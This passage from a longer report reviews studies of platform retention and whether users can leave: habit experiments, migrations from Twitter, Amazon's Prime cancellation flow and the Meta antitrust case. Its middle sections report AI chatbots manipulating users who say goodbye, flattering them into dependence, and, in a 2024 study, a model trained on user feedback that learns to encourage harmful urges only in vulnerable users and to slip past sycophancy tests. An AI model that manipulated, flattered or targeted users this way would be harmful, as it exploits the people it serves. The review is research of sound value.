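The ideal experiment would randomly assign users to be manipulated or left alone, then compare how many in each group still used the platform a year later. Researchers would be very unlikely to get permission for it, and a company that ran one would have little reason to publish the results. The available studies address parts of the question, such as how long a habit lasts or whether people say they would use a chatbot again.

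### How use today feeds use tomorrow

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that paid people to use social media less and measured their use after the payments stopped. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

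About a third of the effect therefore remained soon after the payments ended, and about a fifth remained later. If habits grow the same way they shrink, a feature that added an hour of use a day for three weeks would still add about 20 minutes a day in the three weeks after the company removed it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment only reduced use.

People can have habits without being dependent on them, such as practising the guitar every evening. To find out whether people used the apps more than they wanted to, Allcott and colleagues let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them immediately. Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over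 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

Allcott and colleagues estimated from the two treatments that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is more than double the direct effect of the limits because scrolling too long today strengthens the habit, which leads to more scrolling tomorrow. The estimate depends on their model of how habits build up and fade.

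Participants predicted fairly accurately how long the effect of the payments would last. But those who knew three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut back hardly did so beforehand, even though starting early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Their response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, as the far-sighted users in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction do. Users seem to know they have a habit but ignore it when deciding how much to use their phones.

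The experiment supports the view that people return to apps partly because they used them recently, and that some of this use is unwanted. It does not show that manipulation causes the unwanted use, because the researchers changed payments and limits, not the apps themselves. The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so the limit-setting tool alone would probably have had less effect. But adjusting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated self-control problems larger.

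Overuse may not lead people to quit, either. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can therefore lose a lot to overuse and still be better off keeping the app, like the users in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model.

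### Tired viewers can still return

Becker and Murphy's theory says that past use can make present use more attractive. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for this effect in the records of two short-video platforms. One dataset covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million views, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou. They scored each video's appeal to a viewer by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video the viewer watched. They then fitted the equation

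appeal = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is the time already spent watching in that session, with past viewing fading over time. If *w* is positive, earlier watching makes the current video more appealing. It was positive in both datasets. By their estimate, appeal grew for about 6.7 minutes on one platform and 4.9 on the other before fatigue set in. Shoppers on the retail site Taobao showed almost no such build-up.

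Fatigue may not limit how far a platform can exploit its users, because a viewer who gets tired after seven minutes can close the app and open it again at lunch. The study did not measure whether people came back. Its measure of past watching fades by 90% from one video to the next, so it mostly captures momentum between neighbouring videos rather than a habit that grows over weeks. The score also counts watching to the end as a sign of appeal, even when the viewer would rather have stopped.

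Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate viewers and showed it a more varied selection of videos. The simulated build-up peaked after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* turned negative. They recommend variety to protect teenagers. For adults, they suggest platforms could use the same simulator to schedule videos so that people stay for the long term without burning out. A patient company could therefore use knowledge of when viewers tire to keep them coming back, as well as to help them stop.

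### What happens after a goodbye

Companion chatbots offer a more direct test, because some of them manipulate users when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports on 1,200 short chats on six popular apps, in which a language model played the user and ended by saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

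The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. On average, people who got the neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other manipulative replies also prolonged the chat, but by less.

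People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hook worked by making them curious, and several of the other replies drew angry messages. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to the software. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

A separate experiment measured the risk of losing users. In it, 1,137 people each saw one of the same exchanges on a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of the two experiments. Its last two columns estimate how far users' monthly chance of staying would have to fall, in percentage points, to cancel out the income gained from extra time spent. The calculation assumes that income rises in proportion to time spent, that every 15-minute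 chat ends in a goodbye, and that users otherwise have a 98% chance of staying each month.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time compared with a neutral reply | Change in intention to leave | Break-even fall, γ = 0.5 | Break-even fall, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at something more to say | 82 seconds | −3 (not significant) | 9.1 | 0.27 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 47 seconds | +28 | 5.3 | 0.16 |
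| Demands an answer | 39 seconds | +15 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 27 seconds | +2 (not significant) | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 26 seconds | +24 | 2.9 | 0.08 |

A company with a monthly discount factor of 0.5 would profit from letting its chatbot plead unless this drove away almost three extra users in every hundred each month. For a more patient company, with a factor of 0.99, pleading would lose money if it drove away just one extra user in about 1,200. Pleading raised the intention to leave by 24 points. Nobody knows how many points of stated intention correspond to one real departure, but the patient company's threshold is so low that it would probably do well to stop the pleading.

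The hook looks profitable in both the short and long run, because it held people longest and did not detectably increase their intention to leave. People did recognize it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so noticing a tactic does not always make them want to leave. On these figures, a patient company worried about losing users would replace crude manipulation with smoother manipulation rather than stop manipulating.

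If users pay a flat monthly fee instead, any tactic that drives them away loses money. The hook would make money only if it also made people more likely to renew, and neither experiment tested whether it did.

Each person in these experiments also received only one reply. Someone whose chatbot has "one more thing" to say every night may soon stop being curious, particularly if what it says is never interesting. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of misleading products, long-term profit depends on how long the appeal lasts.

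The apps do not seem to use the most profitable mix of replies. Pleading and physical restraint made up about a third of the manipulative replies in the audit, even though they raised users' intention to leave the most. The hook made up only 16%. The replies may have come from training the characters on dramatic fiction rather than from a plan to retain users. If so, a company that began to optimize for retention might drop the most alarming replies and use more of the subtle ones.

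*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up users of Character.AI after about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 (25%) no longer used chatbots at all, which corresponds to roughly a 98% chance of staying each month. But 63% of the original participants did not answer it, and they may have been more likely to quit. Many people leave companion chatbots, then, but the study does not show whether manipulation drove them away. It also finds that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being because people interact less with others, so the users who stay are not necessarily the ones who benefit most.

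### Why flattery brings people back

Flattery is less likely than pleading to put people off, because it feels like good service. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with people and praise them too readily, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either defended their behaviour or criticized it.

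After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Many participants in these experiments called the flattering replies objective or fair, and people who mistake flattery for an honest opinion have no reason to leave because of it.

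The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot told people their behaviour was unjustified. Some of the 13% difference may come from people not wanting to be criticised again. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. A second model removed any praise or agreement from the neutral chatbot's replies. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most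 useful advice.

The researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with one of these chatbots over 12 sessions. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others.

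This suggests another way manipulation could make people return. Users compare a service with its alternatives, and for comfort or advice, one alternative to a chatbot is a friend. If flattery makes friends seem less understanding, the chatbot becomes harder to give up even if it gets no better. But the effect was small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

The trial cannot show whether flattery improves retention. About 84% of the people with a chatbot finished all 12 sessions, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups. But Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing, so people had a reason to return whether or not they liked the chatbot.

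Flattery might still drive people away later, but only if they connect the harm with the chatbot's advice. Someone who refuses to apologize on a chatbot's advice may lose a friend and regret it without blaming a conversation that felt helpful at the time. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI's trial of its flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, came closer than any of these experiments to measuring whether users came back. Based on retention alone, the company would have had a reason to keep the update. It withdrew the update because users complained, not because they left.

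Users later pressed for the opposite. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer model they were attached to, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

Hirschman thought that complaints have more effect when customers can also leave, and the cancellation threats in August fit his account. Without figures on cancellations, outsiders cannot tell how much the threats mattered. But the threats pressured OpenAI to restore a model that people had grown attached to, not to make its chatbot less likely to foster attachment.

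Some of this attachment came from people who preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, rather than from dependence. The version they wanted back was also not the April update. Still, a company that responds to the threat of users leaving will try hardest to please those who would miss the product most, and these may include the people who depend on it.

### When only a few users are susceptible

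People can differ widely from the average. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of social media use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% must account for at least a quarter of the excess use. A platform that wanted to exploit weak self-control would gain little from most users compared with what it could gain from a few.

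*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as taking drugs. Most users were independent and rewarded sound advice, but some were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement to act on their urges. The model also saw background information about each user that contained hints about which kind they were.

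Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations, but these measures sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

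This early demonstration used a small model and invented users whose descriptions stated their weaknesses. Real people give less obvious clues, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has many more of them. The experiment also rewarded immediate approval, not return visits, so while it shows that a system can learn to target people, it doesn't test whether targeting makes them come back.

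Targeting could let a company manipulate susceptible users without being restrained by the risk that others will leave. Suppose that every user has a 98% chance of staying each month. A manipulative trick raises this to 99.5% for the 2% of users who are susceptible but lowers it by 0.1 percentage points for everyone else. If the company uses the trick on everybody, average retention falls by about 0.07 points, so a patient company has a reason to stop. If it uses the trick only on the susceptible users, average retention rises by 0.03 points. The resistant users no longer protect the others by leaving, just as Ana no longer protected Ben once the app could show them different numbers of ads.

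The people affected stay four times as long, an average of 200 months instead of 50, but the change would be hard to see in the company's overall figures. An experiment would need about 3.4 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.03 percentage points in retention. A large platform could run one that size, but its dashboard would show a small improvement in retention without showing that manipulation had caused it.

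Flattery may not follow this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its effects in the three-week trial were no stronger among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. If flattery works on most people, a company doesn't need to find a vulnerable minority, and too few users may resist it for their leaving to matter.

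## Whether people who want to leave can do so

Users who recognize that a service is manipulating them put pressure on it only if they can act on that knowledge. Deleting an account is usually quick, but it is harder to give up contact with friends, an audience, or a feed that took years to tune. Some companies also make the process of leaving slow.

### The price of quitting alone

Studies such as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' on Facebook measure how much money people would want for giving up an app while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also asked what people would want if those around them gave it up too. They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

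In the first step, students decided how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else at their university kept using theirs. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for a given sum, until the answers narrowed their price to a $20 range. A computer drew the actual offer separately. Students whose price was below the offer could be selected and would receive the full offer, so overstating their price could only lose them a deal they wanted.

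In the second step, the researchers said that if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the students at the university, they might ask all of them to deactivate for money. The researchers then asked students again how much they would need to be paid to deactivate, this time supposing that the others had already been asked to.

In the third step, each student chose whether all the participants would deactivate or none would. One student, picked at random, would decide for everyone, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss. Students first chose with no money on offer. The researchers then offered those who chose deactivation money to keep things as they were, and a student who turned down $60 evidently valued everyone's deactivation at more than $60. They offered students who preferred to keep the app money to accept deactivation instead.

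The published appendix by Bursztyn and colleagues gives the averages, along with those for a comparison group of 272 map app users who answered the same questions.

| Value of the app to its users over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| If only the student quits | $55.18 | $47.02 | $48.82 |
| If the others have been asked to quit first | $39.22 | $37.06 | $41.18 |
| If everyone quits together | −$23.91 | −$6.34 | $16.62 |

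A negative value means students would, on average, pay to have everyone off the app, themselves included. Among TikTok users, 60% preferred this, as did 46% of Instagram users.

Together, the three answers show why these people stay. The average user is $24 worse off now than on a campus where nobody uses TikTok, and would be another $55 worse off if they alone quit.

| The average TikTok user | Others use TikTok | Others have quit |
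|---|---|---|
| Uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| Quits | −$79 | $0 |

Each student does better by using TikTok whether or not the others use it, but when they all use it, everyone is worse off than if the app did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that all of them dislike. An agreement to quit together might therefore not last, because each student would be tempted to go back while the others stayed away.

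A company can profit from this without improving its service, because making life worse for people without the service also keeps users from leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from other phone brands in green bubbles, so everyone can see who does not own an iPhone.

The students who would rather live in a world without the app also explained why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. Students seem to stay on Instagram mainly because their friends are there. Habit seems to play a larger role on TikTok, and it would remain even if a student's friends all left.

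### How far to trust these figures

The Instagram average is too close to zero to show that users would be better off without the platform, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$20 to +$7. TikTok's interval runs from −$34 to −$14, so its negative average is unlikely to be due to chance.

A harder problem is that the value of map apps also fell by $32 between the first step and the third, even though people without them are not left out socially. The researchers suggest that some students may dislike big technology companies or other people's phone use. If none of that $32 came from being left out, subtracting the same amount from the falls for TikTok and Instagram would make their average values positive, at about $8 and $26. This correction is probably too large, because disliking other people's phone use is itself a harm from the app. Still, the claim that the average user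 loses from TikTok is less certain than the claim that many users do. Even for map apps, 26% of users preferred that everyone quit, so the 46% for Instagram includes some general objection to phones.

When asked directly, with no money involved, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The method that involved money ranked the two apps in the opposite order, but with both methods, at least 33% of each app's users preferred a world without it.

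Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study that might ask them to deactivate their accounts. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so self-selection exaggerates how common this preference is but doesn't fully explain it.

The mass shutdown never happened, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students anywhere. They concede that their wording was close to deceptive. In the Instagram and map surveys, students put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%, and the Instagram users who thought it more likely were more in favour of one. The sample was also young and mostly female, and giving up an app for a month during the summer holidays is a much smaller step than leaving for good.

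### What happened when people left Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 led to the largest recent test of whether unhappy users can move. Many went first to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts, but few gave up Twitter. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that 2.26% of the people who moved had deleted their Twitter accounts. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that 99% of a sample of about 2,000 people who had joined Mastodon were still tweeting in the month after they signed up, slightly more than in the month before.

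A month may be too short for people to settle in. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) reports that almost half of the people who moved were still active on Mastodon after six months. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024) provide the most detailed record, covering a full year, in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*. They followed academics who had put their names on public lists of scholars on Mastodon, and who were therefore probably more committed than most. The number who posted on Mastodon fell from 7,505 in November 2022 to 2,398 in October 2023, a loss of about 10% a month.

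Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer could also check the Twitter accounts of 3,131 of these academics. About 80% were still posting there after the year ended. About 40% were using both networks fairly regularly, and only 7.4% had settled on Mastodon and locked or abandoned their Twitter accounts. Those still active on Twitter averaged 13,000 followers there, compared with 2,400 for those who had become inactive. Academics with a long history on Twitter were more likely to give up on Mastodon.

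Among information security researchers, many of whom had gathered on a single server of their own, 41% stayed active for about eleven months or more, compared with a quarter of all the academics. Moving as a group seems to help, although people in this field may also be unusually willing to put up with unfamiliar software.

Bluesky, a network that looks and works much like Twitter, attracted far more people. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) reports that it had 3 million registered users when it opened to the public in February 2024 and 25.9 million by that December. But *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) found that an average of 2.4 million people, about 10% of those registered, used Bluesky each day that month.

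Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, looked for Bluesky accounts belonging to 276,431 academics on X (formerly Twitter). By December 2024, 18% had opened one. The rate was 31% in the arts and humanities and 13% in medicine and health. By early 2025, 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not.

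Those figures don't show that joining Bluesky led people to leave X, because those who joined were less likely to have fallen silent on X (17.9% against 31.4%). Counting deleted and silent accounts together, a little over a third of the Bluesky group had stopped using X, compared with about four in ten of the others. Many people therefore left X without moving to a platform the study tracked, and many who joined Bluesky were enthusiasts who used both.

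A court order blocked X throughout Brazil on 30 August 2024, so staying was no longer an option for users there. Over the next 30 days, about 7% of the Brazilian academics studied by Quelle and colleagues joined Bluesky, compared with 0.37% of the whole sample. Because academics elsewhere differed in how many Brazilians they knew, the researchers could also use the ban to test whether people follow their contacts to a new platform. They concluded that contacts have a brief influence. In their matched comparisons, a person's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and was nearly back to normal within a week.

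Having one contact on Bluesky was often enough for someone on X to join, which is surprising if people need to move together. Quelle and colleagues explain that people could join without closing their X accounts. They therefore didn't need to coordinate with others before joining.

Threads, Meta's competitor to Twitter, removed another obstacle to switching by letting people sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people. It gained more than 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in July 2023. Later that month, Zuckerberg told employees that more than half of those who had signed up had stopped using it. Usage then recovered, and Meta reported over 400 million monthly users in August 2025. Letting people bring their contacts helps a new service get started, but only Meta could offer that here because it already held the list of contacts.

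### Obstacles that companies build

Friends and followers keep people on a platform whether or not the company plans it, but Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and video, was deliberate. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), people could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it in the United States from 2016 until the spring of 2023.

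A member first had to find the page for managing the membership, open a menu and click "End Membership". This only opened a page that showed the benefits the member had used, with links back to them. Another page offered cheaper plans. The last page had five buttons. Four of them would remind the member later, keep the membership, pause it or let it run to the end of the paid period, and only the fifth, at the bottom, cancelled it at once. Clicking almost anything else along the way took the member out of the process without ending the membership.

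The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal Amazon document giving the project's goal as keeping more of the members who tried to cancel. The project seems to have worked. Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* describes internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, in which cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. That figure is second-hand, and other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. A lasting 14% fall in the cancellation rate would lengthen the average membership by about 16% (1/0.86), whatever the rate had been before.

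In the profit condition, this kind of design makes *d* negative without making anyone like the service more. The threat of losing customers cannot restrain it, because the customers it affects are already trying to leave. It also makes retention an unreliable sign of quality, since a member who gave up at the third page would appear in Amazon's figures as a renewal, just like one who was happy with the deliveries.

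Amazon denied wrongdoing. In September 2025, the court ruled that Prime falls under a US law requiring online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to provide a simple way to stop the charges. But because the evidence conflicted, the judge left the question of whether Amazon's process had been simple for trial, Courthouse News reported.

The FTC and Amazon settled later that month, soon after the trial began. The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people who had joined Prime without meaning to or had failed to cancel. Amazon must now let people cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. Amazon admitted no guilt. In a statement carried in Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the company said that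 it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

The refunds average about $43 a person, or three months of Prime at the monthly price in the complaint. The whole settlement equals about a tenth of one year's Prime fees, which the FTC had put at $25 billion. A penalty of this size might not have deterred a company that expected to keep the extra income for years before any regulator acted.

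### Leaving an old self behind

Someone can also want to stay on a service but leave behind the profile it has built of them. A woman who has recovered from an eating disorder may want to keep using a video app but never see another diet video. She can leave in this sense only if the ranking system adjusts to her change in tastes.

Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019, is an attempt to put a number on how hard this is. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to book ratings on Amazon. For each reader and each category of book, he multiplied the reader's ratings by how well each book fitted the category and added up the results for each period. This gives a score *c* for the reader's apparent interest in, say, thrillers. The reader's normal range is

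average of recent scores ± 2 standard deviations

A reader's taste for a genre counts as changed when their score for it goes from above their normal range to below it. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reader's normal range for thrillers stays fixed at 2 to 10. If the scores run 11, 8, 6, 4, 1, the barrier is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. If they run 11, 4, 1, it is 4. The higher barrier is meant to show that the first reader had to send more signals before the change registered.

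Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings by 15 million people between 1998 and 2018. After adjusting for how active each reader was and for differences between readers and categories, he found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. This increase fits the concern that recommenders gain from making people predictable, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued about long-horizon training.

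But the data contain no recommendations. The measure uses only people's ratings, so it would also rise if readers had begun to lose interest in genres more gradually for their own reasons. It covers only the about 50,000 readers who rated many books and whose ratings swung from one extreme to the other. The few observations from the early years also have a large influence on the trend. Rystrøm himself says he found no "smoking gun".

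A better test would use fake accounts. Researchers could give two accounts the same history of interest in diet videos, then start skipping the videos on one account and count the days until they disappear from its feed. Rystrøm recommends audits of this general kind, which would measure the system directly instead of inferring its behaviour from customers' reviews.

### What happens when leaving gets easier

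Telephone companies provide the clearest precedent. People who changed operator once had to give everyone a new number. From November 2003, US regulators required mobile operators in large cities to let departing customers keep their numbers. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that within seven months prices had fallen by about 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes and by almost 7% for those with the most. Everyone on these plans benefited from the lower prices, including people who had never considered switching.

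Keeping their number was enough to let phone customers switch operators because customers of different operators could already call each other. But someone who copies their posts and photographs to a new social network still cannot reach friends who stayed on the old one unless the two networks are interoperable, meaning that they exchange messages or posts.

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to a reusable copy of the data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has also required the largest platforms to give users continuous, real-time access to their data. But under regulators' guidance, the 2018 right does not cover what a company has inferred about a person. A user can therefore take their viewing history to a rival,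 but not the profile of their tastes that the old service built from it.

The Digital Markets Act also requires WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, to exchange messages with smaller apps that request it. The duty began with messages between two people, and group chats and calls have later deadlines. In November 2025, Meta announced WhatsApp's first two partners in Europe, BirdyChat and Haiket. Both are small, and WhatsApp users have to switch the feature on before anyone on those apps can write to them. Signal and Threema, two better-known alternatives, had already said they would not connect, because they feared for their users' privacy. Under these rules, the football father who dislikes his messaging app could leave it and still message the other parents only if they changed a setting first. Instagram and other social networks have no such duty.

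In the United States, California and several other states give people a right to a portable copy of their data. Utah went further in 2025 with its Digital Choice Act, written to take effect in July 2026. It requires social media companies to let users take their data and connections elsewhere, and to support open standards that let different services share posts.

No one has measured the effects of these rules, so there is no result to compare with the fall in phone prices. There is indirect evidence from Bluesky, where Quelle and colleagues found that academics who quickly reconnected with their old contacts stayed longer and were more active, by around 10% or more on the main measures. They infer that interoperability would help new networks survive. Some of the difference between academics must arise because keen users look up their contacts sooner, so a law that reconnected everyone automatically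 would probably achieve less. Interoperability may also help less if the platform people are leaving does not take part. Mastodon's servers already exchange posts with one another, but Twitter did not join them, and most of the academics' followers were on Twitter.

### Taking a history to another AI assistant

Switching AI assistants should be easier than switching social networks, because a user's friends don't have to switch too. The main thing a user could lose is the assistant's record of past conversations and of what it has learned about them. Much of this is text. ChatGPT has let users download their conversations since 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to bring memories from other assistants into Claude. A user can also ask the old assistant to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one.

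Data export makes switching easier for someone who uses an assistant to plan meals or write code. It helps less when people are attached to a particular model. Those who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o still had their accounts and past conversations, but they missed the model's manner, which no export file contains. People who depend on a companion chatbot may therefore find it hardest to leave, even where the law and the software make leaving simple. A rival could win them most easily by imitating the qualities that made them dependent.

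### Whether a second account is enough

A defender of the platforms can reply that few people need to leave completely, since a platform also loses when unhappy users keep their accounts but spend more time elsewhere. Similarly, Quelle and colleagues argue that academics who opened Bluesky accounts were insuring themselves against further changes at X, and that the heaviest users were among the most likely to do so. This counts against the idea that people with the most to lose find it hardest to leave.

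Someone who already has 300 contacts on Bluesky would lose much less by closing an X account than someone who has none, so X has more reason to worry about losing that person after an unpopular change. A second account works best for public posting, because a writer can publish the same thing on both platforms. It helps less with party invitations, which usually go out on one app that guests have to use to see them.

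The students in the deactivation study show these limits. Nearly all of them used several platforms. Only 6 of the TikTok users and 17 of the Instagram users had no other account. Yet those with several accounts still valued a world without TikTok at $24 and a world without Instagram at $3, on average. Their other accounts did not free them, because their classmates were still on the app they wanted to be rid of.

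People who stop using a service but keep their account still receive its notifications and can return with one tap. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, this easy return gives a platform less reason to keep people satisfied. Spending less time on a service therefore punishes it for a dull or irritating feed, but does little to counter a tactic designed to bring people back after they have stayed away.

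## Whether rivals offer anything less manipulative

When people spend less time on one app, they often spend more on another, so it matters whether the second app is any less manipulative. The best evidence on where the time goes comes from the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, which made several experiments and many internal documents public.

### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta at the end of 2020. It argued that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe formed a separate market, "personal social networking", in which people keep up with friends and family. The agency said Meta had a monopoly in this market and had protected it by buying two companies that threatened it, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, instead of competing with them. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

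Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) places TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps, which gives Meta about 30% of the time people spend on these apps. Even without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, and American courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65%.

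Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, because the law the FTC sued under lets courts stop only current or imminent violations. He thought personal social networking might have been a separate market when Meta bought the two companies, or when the FTC sued, but he did not decide whether Meta was a monopolist at either time.

The FTC gave notice in January 2026 that it would appeal. According to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026), its main argument is that the judge should have looked at Meta's position when the agency sued, not during the trial. MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026) reports that Meta replied in August. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by the end of that month, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. In October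 the FTC was still urging the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### Where people go when Facebook costs more

The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and measured for four weeks how long they spent on each app on their phones. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, and others the same for Instagram. He paid a control group a fixed weekly amount. In effect, List raised the price of an hour on the app from nothing to $4, and the people paid to cut back reduced their use by about two-thirds.

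He then looked at where the time went. Excluding web browsers, which lead to many different sites, both groups moved the most time to YouTube. The next largest share went to Instagram among people using Facebook less, and to Facebook among people using Instagram less. TikTok came third for both groups.

These raw shares can mislead, because a popular app gains time whatever people give up. Someone who already spends 10% of the day on YouTube, and gives it 10% of an hour freed from Instagram, is only carrying on as usual. List therefore calculated

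ratio = share of the freed time that went to an app / share of time the app had before

A ratio of 1 means the app gained no more than its usual share. If the same person gave YouTube 25% of the freed hour, the ratio would be 2.5, which suggests YouTube takes Instagram's place.

| App that gained time | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
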